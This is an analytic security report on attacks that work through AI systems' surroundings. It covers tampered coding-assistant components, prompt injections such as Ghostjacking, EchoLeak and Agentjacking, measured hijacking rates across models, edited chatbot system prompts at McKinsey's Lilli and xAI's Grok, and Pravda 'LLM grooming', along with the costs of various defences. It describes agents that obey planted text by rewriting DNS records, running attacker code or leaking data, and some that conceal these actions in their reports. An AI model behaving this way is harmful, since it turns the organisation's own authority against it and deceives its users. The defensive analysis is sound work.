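In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that frontier models, the most capable ones available, "remain highly resilient to direct compromise". It saw attackers targeting the components that make them useful, such as software libraries, connectors to outside data and skills. This description of attackers' targets fits the evidence well. In the four main cases, attackers used a token with excessive permissions, a flawed workflow, a compromised scanner and a shared settings file. They did not alter a model or break into its provider's systems in any of these cases. The attacks that Google reported in November followed the same pattern.

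The claim that the models are resilient is harder to support. Attackers usually take the easiest route, so a lack of successful attacks on the models could simply mean that the components were easier to reach. Google also develops frontier models, and it can see much more of how people use its own models than of how they use its rivals' models.

A model can also help an attacker without being compromised. Google's May report itself describes hackers who got Gemini to help them look for flaws in routers by telling it to act as a security expert. GTG-1002 used a similar cover story with Claude. In the Nx attack, the malware simply asked the assistants for secrets, and the assistants appear to have searched for them. Defenders can reasonably take Google's judgement as a reason to secure the components first, but it would be a mistake to assume that a well-trained model will refuse an attacker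 who reaches it through them.

The judgement also concerns models that a provider hosts and protects. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own server must itself protect the weights from tampering.

### Controls

The MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE case gives developers a reason to treat an assistant's configuration files as code. Cornelißen recommends that a second person review changes to them, especially to hooks and to commands that download or run something. Each file should have a named owner who must approve changes. Teams should also check the history of existing projects to find out which hooks they contain and who added them.

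Review only works if an attacker can't switch it off. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used an owner's stolen token to remove the protections on the project's code and force a change through. Developers can also disable hooks, as Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains. Disabling them would block the method MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE used, but teams that rely on hooks to check commands before the assistant runs them would lose that safeguard.

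The main protection for packages is pinning, which means specifying an exact version rather than accepting the newest. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, used pinned packages and was not affected by the March attack. In October the attackers compromised the container images themselves, including those labelled "latest" and "main-stable". A label can be moved to a different image, so a careful team pins the image's cryptographic fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the contents.

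The October download figures suggest that pinning already protects many users. LiteLLM normally has about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 230,000 in the time the malicious version was available on PyPI. The malicious version had about 49,000. Downloads vary during the day, so the comparison is rough, but most downloads in that period were probably of other versions.

Waiting before installing a new version also helps. A one-day delay would have avoided the malicious releases of Nx and LiteLLM, which were available for only hours, but not the compromised Amazon Q extension, which was available for about a week. Delay is risky when the new version fixes a security flaw, particularly now that some attackers use AI to turn published fixes into attacks. Teams therefore need a faster route for urgent security updates, with a person checking each one.

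Pinning and waiting will not stop every malicious component, so developers should also limit what the assistant can reach. They can run it in a container or a separate user account that holds only the files for the current task. Any token it needs should expire soon and cover a single repository. The Nx malware could not have published the stolen secrets with a token that couldn't create repositories. Blocking unfamiliar web addresses would have been less effective, because the secrets went to GitHub, which most developers need.

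Asking the developer to approve commands protects less well than isolation. AWS acknowledges in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that the two assistants could run some common file commands without confirmation, and that attackers could exploit this by putting malicious text in a file. Some of that text could be invisible to the developer.

Isolation makes an assistant less convenient. The retailer's developers could isolate theirs by giving it a copy of the chatbot's code, a database of invented customers and an API key with a low spending limit. They would then have to deploy the finished changes themselves, and they could no longer ask the assistant to fix a fault on the live system.

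## Workplace agents redirected by the text they read

An attacker can redirect a company's agents without installing anything on its computers, by writing text that the agents will read. This is called prompt injection. Workplace agents are good targets because they read text written by strangers, and many can also send messages or change settings.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

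When an employee asks an assistant to summarise an email, the software around the model combines the system prompt, the employee's request and the email into one text. The model processes this text as a single sequence of tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. Labels mark where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the operator's part more weight. But the labels are also tokens, and the extra weight is only a learned tendency, so a sentence in the email that looks like a request also affects the prediction. This may result in a bad summary, but if the model is choosing an action, the software may carry that action out.

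Databases once had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection. A visitor types part of a database command into a website's search box, and the website passes it to the database, which runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C warns security staff not to expect a cure for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. A database treats commands and data differently, so developers can enforce the separation, but a language model only predicts the next fragment of text. Filters, labels and special training are all attempts to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does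 not make, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could remove the compiler's confusion by redesigning how it received permissions, but no known redesign does the same for a language model.

This is a strong argument against any guarantee that a model will ignore injected instructions. It is little evidence of how often a model will obey them, and that rate can fall a long way without reaching zero. It also applies only to the model, and other software can still block the actions a misled model attempts. The NCSC's advice is therefore to limit what the model can do and, if the remaining risk is still intolerable, to consider not using a language model for the job.

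SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them, because websites adopted databases faster than the fix. David C fears the same will happen as companies add AI to most of their applications.

### Ghostjacking

On 9 August 2026, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, researchers from the Israeli startup Tenet Security demonstrated an attack they call Ghostjacking. In their main example, the attacker sends a company's website a request that its firewall is sure to block. The firewall belongs to Cloudflare, whose network carries about a fifth of web traffic. It blocks the request as intended, but it also records the attacker's text word for word in a log. The attacker has written that text to look like the result of a security scan.

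Later, an employee asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests. The agent mistakes the planted text for a genuine finding and tries to fix the supposed problem by changing the company's DNS records, the public entries that browsers and mail servers use to find the company. It then reports the problem as resolved. Visitors to the company's website and email sent to its staff can now go to the attacker, who may be able to use that email to reset passwords on other services.

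The agent is a confused deputy because it uses the company's authority to change the records as an attacker instructs. The attack can succeed without any data leaving the company.

Tenet reported that the attack worked nine times out of ten. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, that figure is for Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model. The demonstration used Cursor, which had permission to read the logs and change Cloudflare settings. An agent with only read access could not have changed the records. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that the tests used the setup Cloudflare recommends. The press accounts don't give the number of trials. If there were only ten, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 98%. Even 60%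 would be alarming, but the result applies to one model and one arrangement of tools.

Infosecurity Magazine also reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, are vulnerable. The claim seems to be based on how many of them use the products involved, since 42% use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, a monitoring service. But a company that uses Cloudflare is exposed only if an agent can also read its logs and change its settings. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup. Six of these were confirmed Fortune 500 companies, far fewer than 250, though Tenet could have missed others.

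Tenet Security has a commercial interest in the problem. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes it as a startup that came out of stealth in June 2026 to protect organisations from rogue agents. Its researchers call monitoring an agent's behaviour, with a kill switch, "the real fix", and its sales sheet offers a kill switch. This is a reason to want independent replication of the nine-in-ten figure, though the mechanism is easy to understand and matches what others have found. Tenet also released a free defensive tool.

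The other two demonstrations used Datadog and Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Both accept reports through keys that companies often leave visible on their websites, so an outsider can submit a false error with a false remedy. When an engineer asked a coding agent to investigate the error, the agent ran the attacker's code. In the Sentry case, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, read the false report first and presented the remedy as its own conclusion, which made the coding agent more likely to trust it.

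Tenet notified all three companies in June. It says they fixed what they could but acknowledge they cannot remove the underlying weakness, because a log has to record what attackers send. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), gives the same warning about phishing mailboxes, fraud alerts and support tickets. Outsiders write much of the content in these, though companies tend to regard them as internal records.

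### EchoLeak, where the aim was still data

A year earlier, the best-known prompt injection against a workplace assistant had the more traditional aim of stealing data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and files. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business. When the employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, Copilot may retrieve that email along with internal documents. The email's instructions cause Copilot to include confidential details in its answer, in a form that the employee's software automatically sends to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to click anything or even open the email.

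Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and both disclosed it on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers.

EchoLeak fits a threat model built around data, where the harm is a leak of confidential information. Blocking requests to unknown addresses is a sensible control against such leaks, although Aim's researchers got round Microsoft's version by sending the request through one of Microsoft's own services. Ghostjacking can do harm without extracting data, because the harmful step is a change to settings that the agent makes through a connection the company has approved.

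Both attacks are repurposing, since the assistant works for a stranger in each, but they call for different precautions. A company could protect itself against EchoLeak by preventing Copilot from reading external email when it answers questions about internal documents, and Microsoft reportedly introduced such options. Employees would then lose answers that depend on email from customers and suppliers. The company would still be vulnerable to Ghostjacking if another of its agents could read firewall logs and change DNS records.

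### New attacks and repeated attempts

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran an early set of government tests of what it calls agent hijacking, described in its January 2025 paper *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich in which an agent handles simulated email, travel, messaging or banking tasks and encounters text that tries to redirect it. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to hijacking then available.

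The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the three environments they were not designed for. The 11% figure measured resistance to known attacks, which is much less useful to a company whose attackers can write new ones.

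CAISI also repeated its attacks, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. Across five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to carrying out a full ransom scheme, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

A simple formula shows why repetition matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

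probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance is about 39% after 100 attempts and passes 50% at the 139th. Sending 139 emails costs almost nothing, so an agent with an excellent test result may still have little protection in a busy inbox.

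The formula often overstates the danger because attempts are rarely independent in the way it requires. Applied to CAISI's 57% success rate for a single attempt, it gives a chance of less than one in a billion that 25 attempts would all fail, but the average success rate CAISI measured after 25 attempts was 80%. The five tasks had very different odds, and repeating an attack does little when the agent almost never performs the task. Suppose half of all agents obey an injected instruction 2% of the time and the other half never obey it. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen agent have only a 43% chance of at least one success, and no number of attempts raises that above 50%.

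*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in a much larger experiment, a public competition that the company Gray Swan organised with AI developers and the UK and US government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final answer concealed this. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

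Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 (35%) did. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the gap, but Opus 4.5 evidently resisted some kinds of attack much better than others. A company whose deployment resembles one of the 13 scenarios where attacks succeeded can take little reassurance from the results in the other 24.

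The competition probably overstates how often an attack would succeed in practice, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. It also shows that the same attack can work in many scenarios and on many models. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

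### The newest models

By autumn 2026 the competition's attacks had mostly stopped working against the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of them succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, then tested whether these models could also withstand an attacker that adapts.

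In each of 100 artificial scenarios, an agent has two unrelated sets of tools. In one, a user wants to book a tutoring session, and the injected text is meant to make the agent record health measurements instead. Sixteen attacking agents worked on each scenario in teams of two. They could make 320 attempts between them, see how close each had come, and share notes on what worked.

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | After all 320 |
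|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |

Here the repetition formula understates the danger. If Gemini 4 Argon had faced the same odds on every attempt, its 87% after 150 attempts would have fallen to about 74% after 320. It fell to 66%, which suggests that the attackers were learning as they went. The attacking agents in these tests also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When the weaker Gemini Flash models attacked instead, Argon resisted every scenario for the first 150 attempts. An unchanged model may therefore become less resistant after its release as attackers get access to better models.

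The defending models may be more secure in use than this test suggests. The researchers switched off Google's filters outside the model, and they chose harmless target actions, so a model could not resist an attack by recognising that the action was dangerous. They chose harmless actions to measure whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, and because an attacker can sometimes combine harmless steps into a harmful result. In a smaller test with Google's filters on, a less capable attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

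Kurakin and colleagues did not test the newest closed models from Anthropic or OpenAI. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) offers a limited comparison. In its tests, text injected into documents succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the much older GPT-4o, and more than 83% against three small open-weight models. Sonnet 5 resisted at least 95% of attempts to override its instructions, extract data or suppress information, so some other kind of attack must have succeeded more often to raise its average to 10.7%.

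An injection can also do harm without achieving the attacker's aim. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October that includes many older models, found that GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its users' tasks under normal conditions and 62.6% when the material it read contained an injection.

### Outside the laboratory

The best evidence from real workplaces also comes from Tenet. Before Ghostjacking, it tested Agentjacking, an attack that plants false error reports in Sentry. HackRead's *Agentjacking* (2026) reports that by 17 June Tenet had identified 2,388 organisations whose Sentry identifiers were exposed. AI assistants at more than 100 companies, including a Fortune 100 technology firm, ran Tenet's harmless test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026). These were working agents with their owners' settings, so the result is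 more persuasive than a laboratory score. However, a success rate can't be calculated because the accounts do not report how many of the 2,388 organisations Tenet tried.

By contrast, the Ghostjacking demonstrations were all controlled laboratory tests, as PointGuard AI, which sells AI security, notes in *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026).

Kurakin and colleagues mention researchers who used prompt injection by putting instructions in their papers asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. This is repurposing on a small scale, because the journal or conference runs the reviewing system and the author makes it serve their own interests. It is also easy, since the author already controls the document.

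EchoLeak has no known victims, but that is only weak evidence that criminals don't use the method. A successful injection leaves a record of an authorised agent using an approved tool, and the agent may hide what it did from its user. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. In that case, the stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's monitoring might not have recorded anything. Criminals may also have had less need for injection because tampered packages and settings files gave them more reliable control of coding agents.

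Better evidence may come from a three-week public bounty that offers prizes for injections against agent products already in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls it the largest and most realistic test of its kind so far.

### What each defence costs

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares several defences on the same 13 workplace tasks, using two small open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each figure for attacks comes from 156 runs and each figure for ordinary work from 78, so differences of a few points mean little.

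| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (1.5B / 7B) | Ordinary tasks completed (1.5B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% / 55% | 59% / 100% |
| Warning, with outside text marked | 42% / 40% | 54% / 100% |
| Outside text marked, plus a detector | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
| Rules tied to the user's task | 1% / 8% | 71% / 99% |

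Training a model to resist these attacks disrupts users least, because they do not have to change how they work. The gap between Gemini 4 Argon and the open-weight models shows how much resistance can vary, and Dziemian and colleagues found that it depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. A model that is too suspicious may ignore useful instructions, such as the installation steps in a project's documentation. Aljumaily and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks defeated two specially trained defences, which also made the models less useful. Even Argon's results would not justify giving an agent unrestricted control of a company's DNS records.

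In the table, filtering with a detector stopped every attack on the larger model without losing any ordinary work, but those attacks were fixed in advance. In a 2025 study that Kurakin and colleagues describe, adaptive attackers raised their success rate against 12 published defences from nearly zero to more than 90%. Aim's researchers had likewise worded the EchoLeak email to get past Microsoft's injection filter. Filters also make mistakes on legitimate text, which may explain why the smaller model completed fewer tasks with one. In tests by Copty and colleagues, a filter that used a profile of the agent's role protected the agent in 85% of cases, compared with 78% for an existing filter, and the two had similar effects on ordinary work. Filters are worth having because they stop crude attacks cheaply, but David C advises buyers to distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection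 altogether.

Human approval takes time and attention. By the repetition formula, a reviewer who misses one bad request in ten has an 88% chance of approving at least one of 20 bad requests. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated reviewers who also tire as requests accumulate. With no other defence, an agent entirely under an attacker's control eventually got approval for a severe action every time. Automatically refusing everything after the first approval request in each session reduced this to 17%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%. These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about human error, not tests on people, but they suggest saving approval for a few important actions. In the Ghostjacking example, the reviewer would also need to see the exact change to the DNS records, because the agent's summary would describe it as a fix.

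Owners can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. An attacker usually has to refine an injection, so David C recommends logging what goes into and out of the model and investigating failed tool calls. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the owner blocks the attacker after five, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of succeeding. This works less well if the attacker can practise on their own copy of the product and send the victim only the finished injection.

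The strongest protection comes from designs that prevent an agent from combining untrusted text with powerful actions. David C repeats a rule from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Strangers can write to a firewall log, and no company would let a stranger change its DNS records, so an agent reading the log should not be able to change them either. The agent could still describe the problem and propose a fix, but the company would lose the automatic repair, which may have been its reason for using the agent. Tenet's first recommendation, to block outbound network access by default, would stop the attacks that download malicious code but not necessarily the DNS change, which goes through an approved connection.

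More elaborate designs preserve more of the agent's usefulness. CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, plans the agent's actions from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text, then checks each action against fixed rules. Aljumaily and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Their own task-based rules did not measurably reduce the larger model's usefulness, and they helped the smaller one by blocking its mistakes. The larger model still attempted the attacker's task in 84% of the attacks on it, but only 8% of the attacks got past the rules. Further attempts would not have raised that figure, because the successes all came from one task and the rules blocked the attack in the other 12.

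However, somebody has to write these rules, and careless ones protect much less. A list of permitted tools let through 67% of attacks on the larger model, because an agent can still use a permitted email tool to write to the wrong person. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentGuardian* that nobody can list every acceptable input for something like a travel agent, which may need to look up any city or landmark. Their system learns rules by observing the agent during a trial period. This saves work but assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the trial, and the rules may later block legitimate but unusual requests.

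The one task that defeated the rules in both Qwen models involved a report on pressure readings. The agent had permission to write the report, and the injected text made it write a false one. Rules about who may use which tool cannot detect a false report, so someone has to compare the report with the readings.

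## Changing what a chatbot tells its users

The false report on pressure readings would do harm only if somebody believed it. Many AI systems have no tools worth hijacking, but people act on their answers, so an attacker who can change those answers may need nothing else to do harm. The attacker could alter the model's weights, but the cases here involve easier routes, through the system prompt or the material a chatbot retrieves before it answers.

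### Lilli: a way in to the instructions

Lilli is the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, which staff use to search the firm's research, analyse documents and plan client work. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent run by the security startup CodeWall got into Lilli's live database. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* explains that the agent found public documentation for more than 200 points of access to Lilli's software, 22 of which required no login. One had a SQL injection flaw. McKinsey's developers had used parameterised queries to protect the values that users submitted, but not the names of the fields that held them. CodeWall says the agent had read and write access to the whole database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of AI processing.

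According to CodeWall, the same database held Lilli's system prompts, and an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command. CodeWall does not report changing any prompts, or publish proof that it could have. The claim is plausible because the flawed access point recorded users' searches, so it must have had some write permission, but outsiders cannot check whether that permission extended to the prompts.

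If it did, an attacker could have changed Lilli's answers for everyone at once without changing its code, and so without going through McKinsey's checks on new software. CodeWall suggests that altered prompts could have skewed financial models and recommendations, removed safeguards, or made Lilli insert confidential details into text that consultants would paste into client documents. Consultants check figures as part of their job, so they would probably have caught a clumsy change quickly, but a slight preference for one supplier would have been much harder to notice.

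McKinsey closed the unprotected access points on 2 March, the day after CodeWall reported them. Its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) said that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics company, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement did not mention the prompts or whether anyone had checked them for earlier changes.

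The security analyst Edward Kiledjian considers the flaw credible but the scale unproven. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), he points out that CodeWall listed 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts without making clear whether its agent had retrieved them or only inferred that they were there. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files were stored separately and "never at risk" (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*). CodeWall and McKinsey could both be right, since CodeWall described what an intruder could access and McKinsey described what it found had been accessed.

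Kiledjian also rejects CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", because that depends on whether the owner logs database changes. Another complaint is that nine days between discovery and publication was too short for a full investigation, but this is weaker if Price is right that McKinsey's staff amended the post and agreed the date. CodeWall did have a reason to present its findings as strongly as possible, since it sells automated security testing and Price is its only employee.

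Kiledjian considers this a conventional failure of web security on a platform that happens to run AI. That accurately describes how the break-in happened. Companies can therefore prevent such break-ins with methods they already know, but they first have to recognise that the prompts are worth protecting.

No one is known to have rewritten Lilli's prompts, but somebody has rewritten a coding assistant's instructions for money. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a bundle for removing the safeguards from OpenAI's Codex. Haiou also changes the assistant's trusted instructions so that Codex keeps advertising a third-party AI gateway. Check Point Research, which discovered Haiou, calls this "prompt adware". The changes are in plain language, so a scanner that looks for malicious programs could easily miss them.

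### Grok: changes from inside

Staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could change the answers of its public chatbot, Grok, without breaking in. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. According to Reason (2025), the instruction appeared in a setting that displayed Grok's reasoning. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he also claimed that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, that Musk was not involved, and that the episode showed the value of keeping prompts open.

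At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. According to Newsday (2025), the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. The replies made nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had written the answer in and had mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended.

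That mistake made the change easy to find. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, fewer people would have received the answer, and most of them would have had no reason to think it odd. People noticed both Grok changes because they were conspicuous or because users could read the instruction, so these cases are a poor guide to how long a careful change would go unnoticed.

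xAI said that an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy, and had got round its process for reviewing code. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and to add checks so that staff could not change them without review. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds a third promise, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

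Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed a software update on 7 July, which had brought back old instructions. These were live for 16 hours and told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people "who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI did not describe this change as unauthorised. A reviewer who checked only proposed edits to the prompt could have missed it, because the fault was in the software that assembled the prompt.

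Publishing the prompts did not help either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noticed that the sentence about political correctness was missing from every version xAI had posted. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended updating them automatically whenever a new prompt went live. By November 2025, the collection covered Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and two other sets of prompts, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page still listed the last update as 18 November 2025, although the company had updated several of its other projects that month. The public copy was probably out of date, though it is possible that Grok's instructions had not changed for ten months.

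If xAI's account is accurate, the February and May changes were repurposing by insiders, because an employee used the company's chatbot for a purpose the company had not approved. Outsiders have only xAI's word for that. xAI did not publicly name the employee in either case, and both changes suited the views or interests of the company's owner.

Changes that xAI made openly to Grok's system prompt also shifted its answers. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions through its programming interface, using different system prompts that xAI had published over time, which helps to separate the effect of the prompts from that of changes to the model. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that, by 11 July 2025, xAI's edits had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, though Grok still leaned left on social topics such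 as abortion. These edits were not repurposing, since a company may decide how its own product answers, but they could still have misled a user who relied on Grok to be neutral.

### Pravda: no break-in at all

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that promote the Russian government's views. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* puts their output at about 3.6 million articles. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people.

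A chatbot that searches the web adds the pages it finds to the text it answers from. Articles can also end up in the data that companies use to train later models. A publisher can therefore influence chatbots just by putting enough articles where a search engine or a training crawler will find them, a practice called LLM grooming. These articles contain false claims that the model may repeat as fact, whereas attacks that redirect workplace agents use hidden instructions.

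NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks misinformation, tested 10 leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, debunked them in 48%, and gave no clear verdict in the other 18%.

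*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), an academic study published that October, found far less. Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues, writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked narratives from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated false claims, and 8% referred to Pravda websites. The researchers add in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* that most of those references were made to debunk the content.

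Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard asked only about false claims known to be circulating on Pravda sites, and such questions are the most likely to lead a chatbot to those sites. NewsGuard's audits also usually put each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. The last two push the chatbot towards a false answer. Alyukov and colleagues mixed general and specific questions because they reasoned that successful grooming should show up in both.

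The choice of questions may not explain everything. The academic study included some of NewsGuard's claims, and none of the four chatbots referred to Pravda when asked whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*). AI companies had also had months to respond to NewsGuard's publicity, and the researchers tested fewer chatbots. With only 13 questions, changing one or two could have moved their figure noticeably.

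Both figures measure how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda when asked about claims like these, not how often they do so across all answers. If a chatbot answered 100 million questions a day and one in 10,000 concerned such a claim, it would give about 3,300 false answers a day at NewsGuard's rate and about 500 at the academic rate. The total depends as much on how often people ask such questions, which neither study measured, as on how often the chatbot fails.

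A chatbot repeating a Pravda claim is also weak evidence that the network caused the error, because the chatbot could have picked up the claim from the state media that Pravda copies. Citations of Pravda sites are better evidence, but they would not reveal any influence through training data, which could also be indirect. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources, and AI companies train their models on Wikipedia.

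The researchers attribute the references to Pravda to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. The references were concentrated in questions that mainstream outlets had covered poorly, so a chatbot that cited the network may have found nothing better. The researchers conclude that scarce information is a bigger problem than foreign manipulation. That seems right about how often chatbots fail, but the two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps, whether or not it aims at them. In a threat model, the gap is the weakness and the network is one party that can exploit it.

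The newest evidence is milder still, but very limited. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published an informal retest (UTS, 2025) in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed as false two of the claims NewsGuard had tested, and linked to fact-checkers. Companies have since replaced the models behind all these figures, so even the 5% describes chatbots that few people now use.

### What a data-centred threat model misses

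An intruder could edit the system prompt of the retailer's chatbot so that it gives customers who ask about a refund a phone number, then answer the calls and ask for card details. Nothing would leave the customer database, and the chatbot would handle its usual number of conversations at its usual cost, so neither the transfer alarm nor a spending alert would sound. The customers would lose money, and some would complain to their banks rather than the retailer. A threat model that lists only the retailer's records and losses would omit this attack.

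McKinsey's public reply shows the same gap. It addressed whether anyone had taken confidential data, which is what clients and regulators usually ask after a break-in. A client who had paid for advice based on altered answers would have needed to know whether anyone had tampered with the chatbot. That client would also have been two steps from the attack, with no way of knowing that an AI system had been involved.

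False material is even harder for an operator to notice when it comes from outside the system. A chatbot that relies on a Pravda article has run a normal search and followed its approved instructions. The only sign of trouble is the wrong answer, and the people most likely to ask are those who don't already know the right one, so they may not spot the error.

Repairing the damage is harder too. A company that loses records can usually work out whose they were and warn those people, but one that discovers a tampered prompt has to find out which answers the prompt affected. It can do so only if it has kept the answers and recorded which version of the prompt produced each one. X deleted many of Grok's replies about South Africa, but that didn't help people who had already read them. Keeping the answers also creates a risk, because attackers may be able to read them, as CodeWall says it could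 with past conversations at McKinsey.

### Controls and their limits

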